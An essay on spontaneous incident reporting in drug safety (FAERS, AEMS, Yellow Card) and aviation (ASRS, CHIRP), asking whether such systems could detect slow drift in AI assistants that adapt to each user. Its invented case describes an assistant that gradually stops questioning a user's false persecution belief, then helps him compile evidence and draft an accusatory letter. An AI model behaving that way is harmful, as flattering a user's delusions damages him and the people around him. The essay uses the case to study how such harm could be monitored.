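# Spontaneous incident reporting and its fit for AI products that adapt to each user

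## What spontaneous reporting is, and what slow drift asks of it

Spontaneous reporting is a way of learning about harms from a product or activity already in use. Anyone who notices a suspected harm can report it to a body that collects such reports but does not look for cases itself. The best-known systems are for medicines, and include the US database FAERS, which AEMS replaced in March 2026, and the UK's Yellow Card scheme. Aviation has its own confidential systems.

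AI products have no settled equivalent of spontaneous reporting. Some now keep a memory of each user, and their responses to that person can change over months. Spontaneous reporting developed around pills and aircraft, where harm usually happens at an identifiable time and place. Whether it can also detect harm that builds slowly, and differently for each user, depends on what each part of a reporting system needs to work.

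### Why regulators rely on reports

The German company Chemie Grünenthal released thalidomide in the late 1950s as a sedative, and doctors were soon giving it to pregnant women for morning sickness. Companies sold it in 46 countries. It caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children before most countries withdrew it in 1961 and 1962, according to Vargesson's *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* (2015).

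Widukind Lenz, a German paediatrician, and William McBride, an Australian obstetrician, separately linked thalidomide to congenital abnormalities. In *Thalidomide and Congenital Abnormalities*, a letter of a few lines to *The Lancet*, McBride (1961) reported multiple severe abnormalities in almost 20 per cent of babies whose mothers had taken the drug, against a usual rate of about 1.5 per cent for congenital abnormalities of any kind. He ended by asking whether readers had seen the same. *An historical overview over Pharmacovigilance* treats the letter as, in effect, a spontaneous report, and dates the organised, regulated reporting of drug reactions from the thalidomide disaster.

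The general case for such reporting is that trials before approval are too small to show rare harms and too short to show late ones. *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval* (Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues, 2026) covers 498 new medicines that the European Union approved between 2011 and 2023. The median number of people who had received a medicine before its approval was 1,787 for ordinary medicines and 333 for orphan medicines, which treat rare diseases. If a harm affects one user in N, the chance that a trial of n people contains at least one case is 1 − (1 − 1/N)ⁿ. For a harm that affects one user in 10,000, that chance is about 16 per cent with 1,787 people and about 3 per cent with 333, and a single case would prove little anyway.

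Length of use is an even tighter limit. For long-term medicines for diseases that are not life-threatening, the international guideline recommends at least 1,000 people in total, with 300 of them treated for six months and 100 for a year. Bouwman and colleagues point out that the guideline gives no reasoning for these numbers. If a harm appeared towards the end of the first year in one person in a hundred, a group of 100 would contain no cases more than a third of the time.

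Thalidomide is a poor example of the point about size, because at a rate near 20 per cent, a trial that followed fifty women through early pregnancy would have produced about ten affected babies. What testing Grünenthal did remains in dispute, but the problem was more likely who took part than how many. Monitoring after approval helps with that too, because, as *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* explains, it covers a broader as well as a larger population over a longer time.

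### The basic terms

The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), in force in the European Union since 18 March 2026, defines an **adverse event** as any unfavourable medical occurrence in a patient who has had a medicine, whether or not the medicine caused it. If a mother took thalidomide and her baby has shortened arms, that is an adverse event, and so is a cold she caught the same week.

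An **adverse reaction** is an adverse event that someone suspects the medicine of causing. The baby's shortened arms became a suspected reaction when McBride linked them to the drug. Under the guideline, an event that someone reports spontaneously counts as an adverse reaction even if the reporter says nothing about cause.

A **spontaneous report** is an unsolicited account from a health professional or a member of the public that does not come from a study or other organised data collection. Reports that follow a newspaper story or a lawsuit still count as spontaneous, so a sudden rise in reports may reflect publicity.

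A **near miss** is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Doctors now prescribe thalidomide for multiple myeloma and complications of leprosy, under schemes that check patients are not pregnant. If a pharmacist stops a packet from reaching a pregnant woman, the error is a near miss because it caused no harm.

A **signal** is information that suggests a new link between a product and a harm, or a new aspect of a known one, strongly enough to justify checking. This paraphrases the definition in the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Annex I* (2024). McBride's comparison of 20 per cent with 1.5 per cent was a signal but not yet proof, because an illness or another medicine can produce the same pattern. The agency's *Signal management* includes the same caution.

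**Exposure** means how many people used the product and for how long. Without it, we cannot turn a count of harms into a rate. Vargesson writes that we will never know precisely how many women took thalidomide. We therefore cannot divide the number of children harmed, 10,000, by the number of pregnancies at risk.

Even when the number of people exposed is known, a reporting rate depends on how readily people report harms as well as how often harms occur. Dubrall, Domgörgen and colleagues (2026), in *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany*, divided each year's reports by the number of patients with outpatient prescriptions. The rate rose from 4.1 reports per 10,000 patients in 2012 to 12.6 in 2020, with most of the increase between 2017 and 2018. The rate for serious reactions stayed roughly level, so the rise does not show that medicines became more dangerous.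 Consumers' reports of non-serious reactions multiplied, most probably because new European rules required companies to pass them on.

### From a noticed harm to a decision

A spontaneous reporting system is a chain, and a harm has to pass along every link before anyone acts on it:

1. Someone notices a harm.
2. That person suspects the product.
3. That person sends a report.
4. Staff code the report, turning the reporter's words into standard terms that a computer can count.
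5. Analysts find a pattern among many reports.
6. Assessors judge whether the product caused the harm.
7. A regulator or the company does something: adds a warning, restricts use or withdraws the product.

European regulators divide the later part of this chain more finely, into signal detection, validation, confirmation, prioritisation, assessment and a recommendation for action. All of that work starts from reports that have already arrived.

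The first three links together set the reporting fraction, the share of harms that anyone reports:

reporting fraction = P(notice) × P(suspect, given notice) × P(send, given suspicion)

The losses compound quickly. Suppose half of those harmed notice, a fifth of those suspect the product and a fifth of those write in. Then 2 per cent of harms reach the database. Now suppose the harm is gradual, so that one person in twenty notices and one in twenty of those suspects the product. If the same share of those write in, one harm in 2,000 reaches the database, and no statistical method at the fifth link can recover the rest.

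### Slow drift, and two things that resemble it

**Per-user adaptation** is a change in how an AI product behaves towards one person, caused by stored memory, accumulated conversation, a user profile or individual training. Much of it is harmless and useful, as when an assistant stops suggesting meat recipes to a vegetarian. **Slow behavioural drift** is a gradual change in how the product treats a user, in which no single step stands out as an incident. Adaptation is one possible cause of drift.

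When a provider updates a product by replacing or retraining its model, users meet the new behaviour at about the same time. Complaints then tend to cluster after the update, which makes the cause fairly easy to find. Drift instead depends on how long each person has used the product. Someone who began in January and someone who began in June may reach the same point in their fifth month, on dates five months apart. An update may also arrive in the middle of a user's drift and speed it up or undo it.

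Machine-learning engineers use "data drift" for a different problem, in which a model's inputs move away from the data it was trained on. A spam filter trained in 2020, for example, lets more scams through in 2026. The model itself hasn't changed, and engineers can look for the problem by comparing new inputs with old ones. In slow behavioural drift, the product's behaviour towards one person changes, while the combined inputs from all users may look much the same as before.

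The following case is invented. A man uses an AI assistant that keeps notes about him between conversations. In January he writes that a former colleague is interfering with his post and his bank account, which is false. The assistant offers ordinary explanations, such as a late delivery or a forgotten subscription, and suggests that he ring the bank. He objects, and the assistant notes that he dislikes having his account questioned. By March it mentions ordinary explanations only in a closing line. By May it treats the interference as fact and helps him arrange receipts and dates into a file. In August it drafts a letter accusing the colleague of theft, and he sends it. By then he has stopped speaking to his sister, who had doubted him.

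Each reply differs only slightly from the one before. The replies in August are plainly different from those in January, but the man has no reason to compare them and nobody else reads the conversations. Regulators would call the letter and the estrangement adverse events, and would call them suspected adverse reactions only if someone suspected that the assistant had contributed. If the man had noticed in May how readily the assistant agreed with him and had cleared its memory, that would have been a near miss. He would have had no obvious place to report it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses with AI.

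### Four assumptions under strain

Spontaneous reporting works best when the event is noticeable, the product can be identified, an unaffected group is available for comparison, and the onset can be dated. Thalidomide's birth defects met all four conditions reasonably well, but the case of the man and his assistant fits none of them well.

Doctors noticed thalidomide's harm because the birth defect was visually striking and had been almost unheard of, as the epidemiologist Jan Vandenbroucke argues in the James Lind Library's *Thalidomide an unanticipated adverse effect*. An assistant that agrees with its user a little more each week produces no such event. Some definitions of an AI incident would therefore exclude it. The AIAAIC Repository, a public collection of AI incidents and controversies, requires "a sudden known or unknown event", whereas the OECD also admits a "series of events".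 Even the wider definition leaves unclear when a single incident begins and ends, which Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem.

They also observe that providers may be unable to detect incidents with diffuse effects, in which case detection depends entirely on reports from the people affected. In the invented case, the man affected is hard to rely on for a report because he is pleased with the assistant, and the harm is partly his growing certainty that he is right. His sister can see that something is wrong, but she has not read the conversations and may well suspect an illness before she suspects software.

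Suppose the sister does write in. Under the European guideline, a valid report on a medicine needs an adverse event or similar observation, a suspect product, an identifiable patient and an identifiable reporter. Naming the product was manageable even for thalidomide, sold as Distaval in the UK and Contergan in Germany, because every packet contained the same substance. The sister can name the assistant's brand and perhaps its version, but millions of people share those. Her brother was using that model together with eight months of his own notes and conversations, a combination nobody else has. A report that gives only the brand groups his case with those of people whose assistant behaved quite differently.

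Comparison is harder still, because it needs a group that the harm has not reached. McBride could compare his own patients with the ordinary rate of abnormalities, and Lenz compared mothers who had taken the drug with the general population. *Evaluation of adverse drug reactions in cancer-related settings using diverse real-world data* describes disproportionality analysis, in which analysts of modern databases check whether a harm appears more often in reports on one drug than in reports on other drugs. If rival assistants also adapt to their users and become more agreeable, the harm may make up the same share of reports on each, and no product would stand out. Averages within one product can also mislead. If the assistant became more compliant with half its users and more argumentative with the other half, by equal amounts, the average would not change.

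Dates also matter in judging cause. Thalidomide damages the embryo between about day 20 and day 36 after fertilisation, so doctors could check whether a mother had taken it then. Karimi, Star and colleagues (2013), in *The Impact of Duration of Treatment on Reported Time-to-Onset*, note the importance of the interval between starting a drug and the onset of a reaction. The reporting format relies on there being a moment of onset. The European Medicines Agency guideline describes a case report as concerning one patient "at a specific point of time". *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* calls the result a "glimpse through a keyhole", because a report usually covers only the day of the reaction. The man with the assistant has no correct date to report, though he could defend any date between January and August.

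People have sometimes traced a harm to a drug even when it had no clear or early onset. Thalidomide also caused a slow harm, a nerve disorder in people who took it for long periods, with tingling that began in the feet and later reached the hands. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* recounts that a doctor, Leslie Florence, came to suspect the drug because the symptoms subsided when patients stopped taking it. With diethylstilboestrol, a hormone drug once given in pregnancy, the harm appeared in the next generation. The mother of a young woman with a rare vaginal tumour suggested that the cause might be the drug she had taken two decades earlier. The disease was rare and unmistakable, which made up for the long delay, as relief on stopping the drug had done with thalidomide. The man with the assistant, by contrast, has nothing he would call a symptom and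 no wish to stop using it.

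## How drug safety reports are collected: FAERS, AEMS and the Yellow Card scheme

In the United States, patients, doctors and pharmacists can voluntarily report a suspected side effect of a drug to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) through its MedWatch programme. They can also tell the manufacturer, which must pass the report on to the FDA. Merck Manuals' *FDA Adverse Events Reporting System (FAERS) Public Dashboard* labels reports sent straight to the agency "direct" and those from manufacturers either "expedited" or "non-expedited".

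An expedited report concerns a reaction that is serious and missing from the product's label. A reaction is legally "serious" if it involves death, a threat to life, hospital admission, lasting disability, a birth defect or another medically important condition. In the US, the manufacturer must report such a case within 15 calendar days of learning of it. It can send its other reports in a periodic submission, which is quarterly for the first three years after approval and yearly after that. Tingling feet would normally be reported in a periodic submission. In the European Union, companies have 15 days to report serious reactions and 90 days to report the rest.

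Under these rules, a report about the man with the AI assistant would probably also take the slower route, because a false accusation and a broken relationship with his sister are not legally serious harms unless a doctor counts his false belief as a medically important condition.

The US rules for medical devices are usefully wider because they also cover some near misses. According to FDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*, a manufacturer must report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a repeat would be likely to cause death or serious injury. Hospitals and nursing homes also have to report deaths and serious injuries in which a device may have played a part.

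Relying on companies for reports can leave harms uncounted. More than 95 per cent of device reports come from manufacturers, who normally have 30 days to file. RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, describes a study which found that nearly a third of manufacturers' initial reports from September 2019 to the end of 2022 did not meet the requirements. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) covers newer research which found that FDA had accepted incomplete, inaccurate and late information from some companies. The researchers estimate that at least 12,000 adverse events went uncounted as a result. An AI provider would be in a similar position, since it holds the conversation logs and has little commercial reason to look for harm in them.

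### Turning an account into a record

A valid report needs an event, a product, a patient and a reporter, but it can contain very little detail about them. For example, a patient counts as identifiable if the report gives their age or sex. When a report lacks one of the four, the company has to try to obtain it.

Since 1 October 2026, FDA has required companies that send reports from their own databases to use E2B(R3), an international electronic format. The agency has also begun accepting a new code that distinguishes cases found through organised data collection on a digital platform from spontaneous reports. An AI provider that reviewed samples of its logs would need to make the same distinction, because the cases it found would otherwise look like a surge in complaints.

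Staff then translate the reporter's words into MedDRA, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities. It has five levels, running from more than 80,000 everyday and clinical phrases at the bottom to 27 broad classes at the top. The woman's symptom climbs through them like this:

| Level | Term |
|---|---|
| Lowest level term | Pins and needles |
| Preferred term | Paraesthesia |
| High level term | Paraesthesias and dysaesthesias |
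| High level group term | Neurological disorders NEC (not elsewhere classified) |
| System organ class | Nervous system disorders |

Analysts usually count preferred terms, which are standard headings that group different words for the same reaction. If a patient writes "tingling" and a doctor writes "paraesthesia", both reports fall under one heading. The heading leaves out details, such as that the tingling began in the toes and spread upwards over weeks.

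For the man with the assistant, a coder would easily find the term "delusion". But MedDRA describes what happens to patients, and the more informative fact about his case is that the product agreed with him more readily in May than in January. Device reports handle this better because submitters choose separate codes for what went wrong with the device and for the effect on the patient, according to FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*. The 2025 lists contain 885 device problems and 1,144 patient problems. An equivalent list for AI products could include "agreement increased over time" or "stopped offering alternative explanations". Analysts could then count such changes even when the harms that followed were different.

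Device reports also record whether the manufacturer got the device back and examined it. For an adaptive assistant, the equivalent evidence would be the user's stored notes and conversations, which someone would have to save before the user deleted them or the assistant rewrote them.

The same event can enter a database more than once. If the Ohio woman writes to FDA and her doctor calls the manufacturer, the database records the problem with her feet twice. For medical devices, a hospital, a distributor, a manufacturer and a voluntary reporter who all report one event create four records, according to FDA's *MDR Data Files*. *Duplicate detection in adverse drug reaction surveillance* (Norén et al., 2007) describes a method for the World Health Organization's global database that scores each pair of reports on how well their details match. A match on something rare, such as an unusual drug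 or an exact date of onset, adds more to the score than a match on something common, such as sex. FDA still warns that its data contain many duplicates.

Gradual harm would make duplicate reports harder to recognize. The sister might date the trouble to May, when he stopped calling her, while a friend might date it to the letter in August. Their reports could then be mistaken for reports about two different men. An account number would show that both reports concern the same man, but relatives rarely know it, so the provider would have to match the reports.

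### Review and what can follow

FDA staff regularly screen the database. A 2007 law required them to do this every two weeks, but Congress dropped the fixed interval in 2016. When reviewers find a possible new risk, they enter it in a tracking system, and the agency names the product in a public list that quarter. According to FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*, a listed product is under evaluation, and the agency has not concluded that it causes the harm.

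The evaluation can lead to no action, a label change, a compulsory risk management programme, suspension or withdrawal from the market, or a demand for more data. The pregnancy checks now required for thalidomide are an example of a risk management programme.

These remedies work because every packet of a medicine is the same. A new warning on the packet reaches the next patient, and a withdrawal removes it from everyone. A warning on the man's assistant would not delete its eight months of notes about him, and the assistant would keep using them.

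### The move from FAERS to AEMS

FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) on 11 March 2026 and moved the FAERS data into it that day. FDA says it previously processed about 6 million reports a year in seven databases, covering products from vaccines to animal food, at a cost of about $37 million a year, or roughly six dollars a report. It expects to save $120 million over five years, which would cut the annual cost to about $13 million.

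AEMS is a smaller change than the announcement suggested. *A Medical Device Manufacturer's First Introduction to the FDA Adverse Event Monitoring* (Boldrick and Fitzgerald, 2026) describes it as FAERS under a new name, with vaccine records added and reports processed in real time. FDA counts VAERS, the vaccine database, among the systems that AEMS replaces, but it runs VAERS jointly with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and has committed to displaying the VAERS data in AEMS. *Adverse Events Centralized*, by the law firm Morgan Lewis, notes that what companies must report has not changed.

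FDA missed its deadline for moving device reports into AEMS. It had promised that AEMS would include reports on all its products by the end of May 2026, but *eMDR System Enhancements*, an FDA notice for companies that file device reports, scheduled the switch for 27 July, after a five-day outage. At the end of July, FDA's website still listed the old device database, MAUDE, as updated monthly and its move to AEMS as planned for 2026, so FDA had not yet confirmed the July switch. The delay affects how many reports AEMS holds, since devices account for more than 2 million reports a year, about a third of the total.

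The largest difference for outsiders is that AEMS publishes reports continuously, whereas FAERS published them every quarter. CIDRAP's *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS* notes that it is unclear how anyone will check the credibility of reports that appear in real time. Morgan Lewis expects more people to misread the figures. FDA still posts its list of possible signals only once a quarter, so a journalist or lawyer may now announce a pattern before the agency has said whether it is investigating it.

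### The Yellow Card scheme

Britain's Yellow Card scheme was a response to the thalidomide disaster. In May 1964 Derrick Dunlop, chair of the new Committee on Safety of Drugs, wrote to every doctor and dentist in the country. He asked them to report any untoward condition in a patient that might be the result of a drug, and supplied yellow reply-paid cards for their reports. A suspicion was enough to file a report. Pharmacists joined the scheme in the 1990s, nurses in 2002 and patients in 2005.

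The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) now runs the Yellow Card scheme, and anyone may use it to report problems with medicines, vaccines, medical devices (including software and AI), blood products and e-cigarettes. Clinicians and patients report voluntarily, while companies are legally required to. The steps that follow are much the same as in the United States. Staff code each report in MedDRA, check for duplicates and look for patterns, and the independent Commission on Human Medicines advises on what to do.

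Avery and colleagues (2011), in *Evaluation of patient reporting of adverse drug reactions to the UK 'Yellow Card Scheme'*, examined 26,129 reports from the two years to September 2007, about a fifth of them from patients. Patients described a median of three suspected reactions per report, compared with two for health professionals. They also wrote more about how the reactions had affected their work, moods and relationships. Professionals' reports more often involved a hospital admission or a death. When the researchers combined the two sets of reports, they found possible signals that they had not found in the professionals' reports alone.

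Those two years brought in about 13,000 reports a year. By November 2022, people had submitted more than 450,000 Yellow Cards for the Covid-19 vaccines. Reporting has also shifted towards the public in Germany. Consumers sent about half of the country's spontaneous reports between 2018 and 2021, according to Dubrall and colleagues, and about 87 per cent of these consumer reports were non-serious. Consumers tended to report dizziness, nausea and headache, which the legal definition treats as non-serious however bad they feel.

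In 2002 the BBC broadcast a programme about the antidepressant paroxetine, and 1,374 people, mostly users of the drug, emailed in. Medawar, Herxheimer and colleagues (2002) analysed the messages in *Paroxetine, Panorama and user reporting of ADRs*. People described sensations like electric shocks in the head when they missed doses or tried to stop, and how hard they found it to come off the drug. Medawar and colleagues argued that Yellow Cards from professionals had failed to convey this. The emails could not show how common the problem was, because they came from people prompted by a television programme, but they did show what it was like, which somebody trying to recognise a new kind of harm needs to know first.

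This is the strongest argument for letting users of AI products, and their families, report in their own words. Such reports would help less in the case of the man and his assistant, because the paroxetine users knew something was wrong with them.

### Fifteen reports and a vaccine

The vaccine RotaShield protected infants against rotavirus, a common cause of severe diarrhoea. The FDA licensed it on 31 August 1998. In the trials, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants and 1 of 4,633 infants in the comparison groups had developed intussusception, a blockage in which one part of the bowel slides into the next. The difference could easily have been due to chance, but the label mentioned intussusception and doctors knew to watch for it.

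*Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* (CDC, 1999) describes the 15 reports VAERS had received by 7 July 1999 of intussusception in infants given rotavirus vaccine. Imaging confirmed every case, and eight infants needed surgery. Thirteen fell ill after the first of the three doses, and twelve fell ill within a week of a dose.

The number itself was not alarming. Intussusception put about 51 infants in 100,000 in hospital each year without any vaccine, and doctors had given about 1.5 million doses. The number of cases to expect by coincidence in the week after a dose was therefore:

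1,500,000 × (1 ÷ 52) × (51 ÷ 100,000) ≈ 15

Although twelve reports are fewer than fifteen, VAERS receives only some of the cases that occur, and these were clustered after the first dose. Preliminary figures from a California health plan and from Minnesota also suggested a raised risk. On 16 July CDC advised doctors to suspend use of the vaccine, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October.

The earliest of the fifteen infants fell ill on 21 November 1998, so less than eight months passed between the first report and the suspension. *Intussusception among Infants Given an Oral Rotavirus Vaccine* (Murphy et al., 2001) later compared 429 affected infants with 1,763 others. The odds of intussusception were about 22 times higher 3 to 14 days after the first dose.

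Like thalidomide's birth defects, this harm was easy to recognise and date, and investigators also knew how many doses doctors had given. If false beliefs became more common among users of an AI assistant, no scan would show it, there would be no agreed background rate for comparison, and users would all be exposed continuously.

### Thirteen years to a warning about gambling

Aripiprazole, sold as Abilify, is a medicine for schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and depression. The FDA approved it in November 2002. Some people who took it developed an overwhelming urge to gamble, and others could not stop shopping, eating or having sex.

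FDA warned the public about the drug in May 2016. It had found 184 cases in its own database and the medical literature, about 14 for each year the drug had been on sale. Gambling was involved in 164 of them. Most of the patients had no history of such behaviour, and the urges stopped within days or weeks after they lowered the dose or stopped taking the drug. US labels already listed pathological gambling as a reported side effect, but FDA judged that this did not convey the nature of the risk.

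The pattern had been visible earlier. *Reports of Pathological Gambling, Hypersexuality, and Compulsive Shopping Associated With Dopamine Receptor Agonist Drugs* (Moore, Glenmullen and Mattison, 2014) identified 1,580 reports of such behaviour among the serious reports that the FDA received between 2003 and 2012. Most of the reports that stood out concerned drugs for Parkinson's disease, which, like aripiprazole, act on the brain chemical dopamine. Aripiprazole had only 37 reports, but that number was still disproportionately high.

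Reports did catch this harm, but the process was weak at its first steps, where someone has to notice the problem and suspect the drug. Gambling is legal and common, and many people who gamble too much have never taken aripiprazole. A doctor treating someone with bipolar disorder might reasonably blame reckless spending on the illness. The patient may feel ashamed or may not see a problem. The revised US label warns that patients may not recognise the behaviour as abnormal, and tells prescribers to ask patients or their caregivers about new urges.

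Of the drug harms here, this is the closest to the case of the man and his assistant, because the product changed what someone wanted to do and he experienced the change as his own choice. FDA responded by asking doctors to put a specific question to patients and the people around them, which goes beyond spontaneous reporting. An AI product has no prescriber to ask the question, so a provider or a regulator would have to arrange for someone else to do it.

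### Publicity and newness

Publicity about a suspected harm can also increase the number of reports, which is called the **notoriety effect** or stimulated reporting.

In 2007, the maker of Eltroxin, a thyroid hormone tablet used in New Zealand, moved production to another country. The tablets looked different and had new inactive ingredients, but the active ingredient was the same. *Thyroxine* (Faasse, Cundy and Petrie, 2009) counts 14 reports of adverse reactions in New Zealand over the previous 30 years and more than 1,400 in the 18 months after the change, nearly a 2,000-fold increase in the yearly rate. Tests found nothing wrong with the tablets.

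Some patients may have reacted to the new formula itself, and changing brands can change how much of the drug a patient absorbs. But *Impact of television coverage on the number and type of symptoms reported during a health scare* (2012), by the same group, compared reports from before and after television news items about the tablets. Symptoms mentioned in the broadcasts became more common in the reports and other symptoms did not, so publicity had changed which symptoms people reported as well as how many people reported them.

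Publicity about one product can also draw attention away from another. Physicians in Germany sent fewer reports on ordinary medicines in 2021. Dubrall and colleagues cite suggestions that the physicians were short of time or prioritized reactions to the Covid-19 vaccines.

News about AI could have the same effects. After a widely read story about a chatbot that reinforced a user's delusions, reports of delusions would probably rise, some of them from families who had finally recognised what they were seeing. Analysts could not take the rise as evidence that assistants had become worse. A harm that no journalist had described, such as a user gradually ceasing to make decisions without the assistant, might still go unnoticed.

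The **Weber effect** is a supposed pattern in which reports on a new drug rise for about two years and then fall, even if doctors prescribe it just as often. J.C.P. Weber described it in 1984 from British reports on anti-inflammatory painkillers. One explanation is that doctors watch a new drug closely and lose interest once its side effects are familiar. British practice encourages this pattern because the MHRA asks for reports of every suspected reaction to newer medicines, but asks clinicians mainly for serious reactions to established ones. A black triangle in the patient leaflet and prescribing information marks the newer medicines.

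The evidence since then is mixed. *Replication of the Weber effect* (Hartnell and Wilson, 2004) found the same rise and fall in voluntary US reports, though it too looked at anti-inflammatory painkillers. *The Weber Effect and the United States Food and Drug Administration's Adverse Event Reporting System* (Hoffman and colleagues, 2014) followed 62 drugs that FDA had approved between 2006 and 2010, and most did not show the pattern. The Weber effect therefore seems to depend on who is reporting and in what period, rather than holding generally. One plausible reason is that most US reports now come from manufacturers, who must report whatever they learn, however long a drug has been on the market.

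For an adaptive AI product, the concern is also that each user may complain less as the product becomes familiar. Someone in their first week with an assistant may notice an odd reply and complain, but be used to such replies by the eighth month. No study of drug reporting settles whether complaints decline this way, but if they do, they would be rarest when a slow drift had gone furthest. A provider could check by recording how long each reporter has used the product and comparing that with how long its users in general have used it.

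## How confidential reporting works in aviation: ASRS and CHIRP

Unlike a patient reporting a side effect, a pilot who reports an incident often has to describe their own mistake, for which the regulator could fine them or suspend their licence. The people who built aviation's voluntary reporting systems therefore had to make honest reporting safe. The best-known are the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in the United States and the Confidential Human Factors Incident Reporting Programme (CHIRP) in the UK. Both deal mainly with near misses and hazards.

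### A warning that stayed inside one airline

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic control clearance while approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia. They descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same clearance in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

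The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a voluntary reporting programme in the spring of 1975. That August it agreed that NASA would receive the reports instead, because NASA neither makes nor enforces the rules for pilots. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), quotes the FAA as recognising that its enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the programme. ASRS opened on 15 April 1976 with FAA funding.

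### From the form to the database

ASRS received about 400 reports a month at first and now generally receives more than 10,000. By April 2026 it had received over 2.3 million in total. In February 2026 it received 8,846, fewer than usual. Pilots sent 69 per cent of those, flight attendants 15 per cent, and controllers, mechanics and dispatchers together about 9 per cent.

FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) and NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* between them set out what happens to each report:

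1. The reporter describes the event in their own words on a form designed for their occupation. A strip at the top of the form carries their name and contact details.
2. Two analysts read the report within five working days. If it describes a crime or an accident, NASA forwards it to the authorities with the name still attached.
3. Analysts combine reports about the same event into one record and choose which records to study in detail.
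4. If something is unclear, an analyst may telephone the reporter.
5. NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it to the reporter, keeping no copy.
6. Analysts remove anything else that could identify the reporter or other people involved, and code the report in standard terms.
7. The record enters a public database, and NASA destroys the original.

The strip carries the reporter's name, so NASA can call the reporter during the analysis. NASA then returns the strip, which the reporter can use as proof of having filed. After that, NASA has no name to give the FAA. The FAA has also promised not to ask for one, and stated in 2021 that nobody had breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

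The analysts are retired controllers and mechanics, and active and retired pilots. NASA does not allow them to hold a continuing job with the FAA or an airline. Their experience means a single report can be enough to act on, since a former controller can recognise a dangerous procedure from one good description. Drug assessors can rarely act on a single report, because one patient's tingling feet could have many causes.

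### What a pilot gains by reporting

The FAA may not use an ASRS report as evidence in an enforcement case unless it concerns a crime or an accident. It can still act on what it learns elsewhere, for instance from a controller who saw an aircraft leave its assigned altitude. In that case it may find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will waive the fine or suspension if:

- the violation was inadvertent;
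- it involved no crime or accident, and did not reveal that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of the rules in the previous five years;
- the pilot can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

The deadline makes it risky to wait and see whether anyone noticed. According to AOPA, pilots often file to obtain the waiver. The waiver brings in reports people would otherwise not make, but it also favours events that have a date and might have broken a rule. A captain who feels that cockpit standards have slipped over a year has less to gain from filing.

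A deadline that ran only from the event would be useless for slow behavioural drift, which has no clear date. The FAA also allows the deadline to run from when the reporter becomes aware of the event, which would work better. If a doctor realised in September that an AI assistant they had recommended to a patient had been reinforcing the patient's delusion since spring, they would have until later that month to report it.

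### A holding pattern drawn two ways

In 2023, NASA issued a notice about the holding pattern at Gipper, a radio navigation beacon. A holding pattern is a loop that aircraft fly while they wait for permission to continue. The FAA checked and found that the pilots' chart and the controllers' chart showed different directions for the loop. A crew could have followed its own chart correctly and still turned towards airspace where the controller did not expect it. The FAA told the Chicago control centre and expected to have the charts corrected by 5 October.

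NASA could not correct the charts itself, because ASRS has no authority to fix anything. It sends alerts, either urgent bulletins or less urgent notices, to whoever has that authority, and discusses some of them in a monthly call with the FAA and others. In February 2026 it issued 36 alerts, about one for every 246 reports received. A quarter of the 1,556 alerts from 2014 to 2023 concerned the condition of airport facilities.

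Near misses provide information that accidents often cannot. The TWA crew died, but the United crew could explain what they had thought the clearance meant. Near misses also reveal a hazard before anyone is harmed. NASA concedes that the number of accidents prevented by this reporting is unknown, but it credits ASRS with contributing to larger changes such as the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential activity in the cockpit during critical phases of flight.

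A chart error is easy to fix because every crew uses the same chart. An AI assistant keeps separate notes about each user, but it writes and uses them in the same way for everyone. Suppose a report included a note that the user disliked having his account of events questioned. An experienced analyst could see, without any statistics, how that note might make the assistant more agreeable each month. The provider could then change how the assistant treats such notes for all users. I think learning from single reports in this way is the most useful practice AI could borrow from ASRS, but it would work only if the analysts had the saved notes and understood how the product used them.

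### CHIRP and the reporter's consent

CHIRP began in 1982 as a joint project of the UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) and the Royal Air Force's Institute of Aviation Medicine. Its founders modelled it closely on ASRS, but staff soon began to work more directly with each reporter. It became a charity in 1996 to stay independent of regulators and employers, although CHIRP notes that its aviation funding still comes from the Department for Transport through the CAA.

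CHIRP is much smaller than ASRS. CHIRP's *Annual Report 2024/25* (2025) counts 477 aviation reports in the year to March 2025, not much more than ASRS receives in a working day. About three-quarters came from cabin crew. The aviation programme had the equivalent of 2.2 full-time staff the year before, supported by boards of volunteer experts.

With so few reports, CHIRP can pursue individual cases. Staff remove the reporter's identity from the report, ask the boards for advice and, if the reporter agrees, take the problem to the airline or the CAA. They then relay the reply. In 2024–25 they raised 69 aviation reports this way, about one in seven, and an exchange can take several months. According to CAA's *Confidential Human Factors Incident Reporting Programme (CHIRP)* (2024), CHIRP refuses anonymous reports because it could not ask the sender for more information or tell them the outcome.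 It deletes the reporter's identity from its records once the problem is resolved, whereas ASRS returns the strip after its own analysis.

CHIRP has no statutory authority and cannot waive a penalty. It protects reporters by keeping their identities secret, and often they need protection from a manager. According to CHIRP's *Aviation Programme*, some people report to it because they fear retribution from their employer, and others because they have already tried the formal channels without success.

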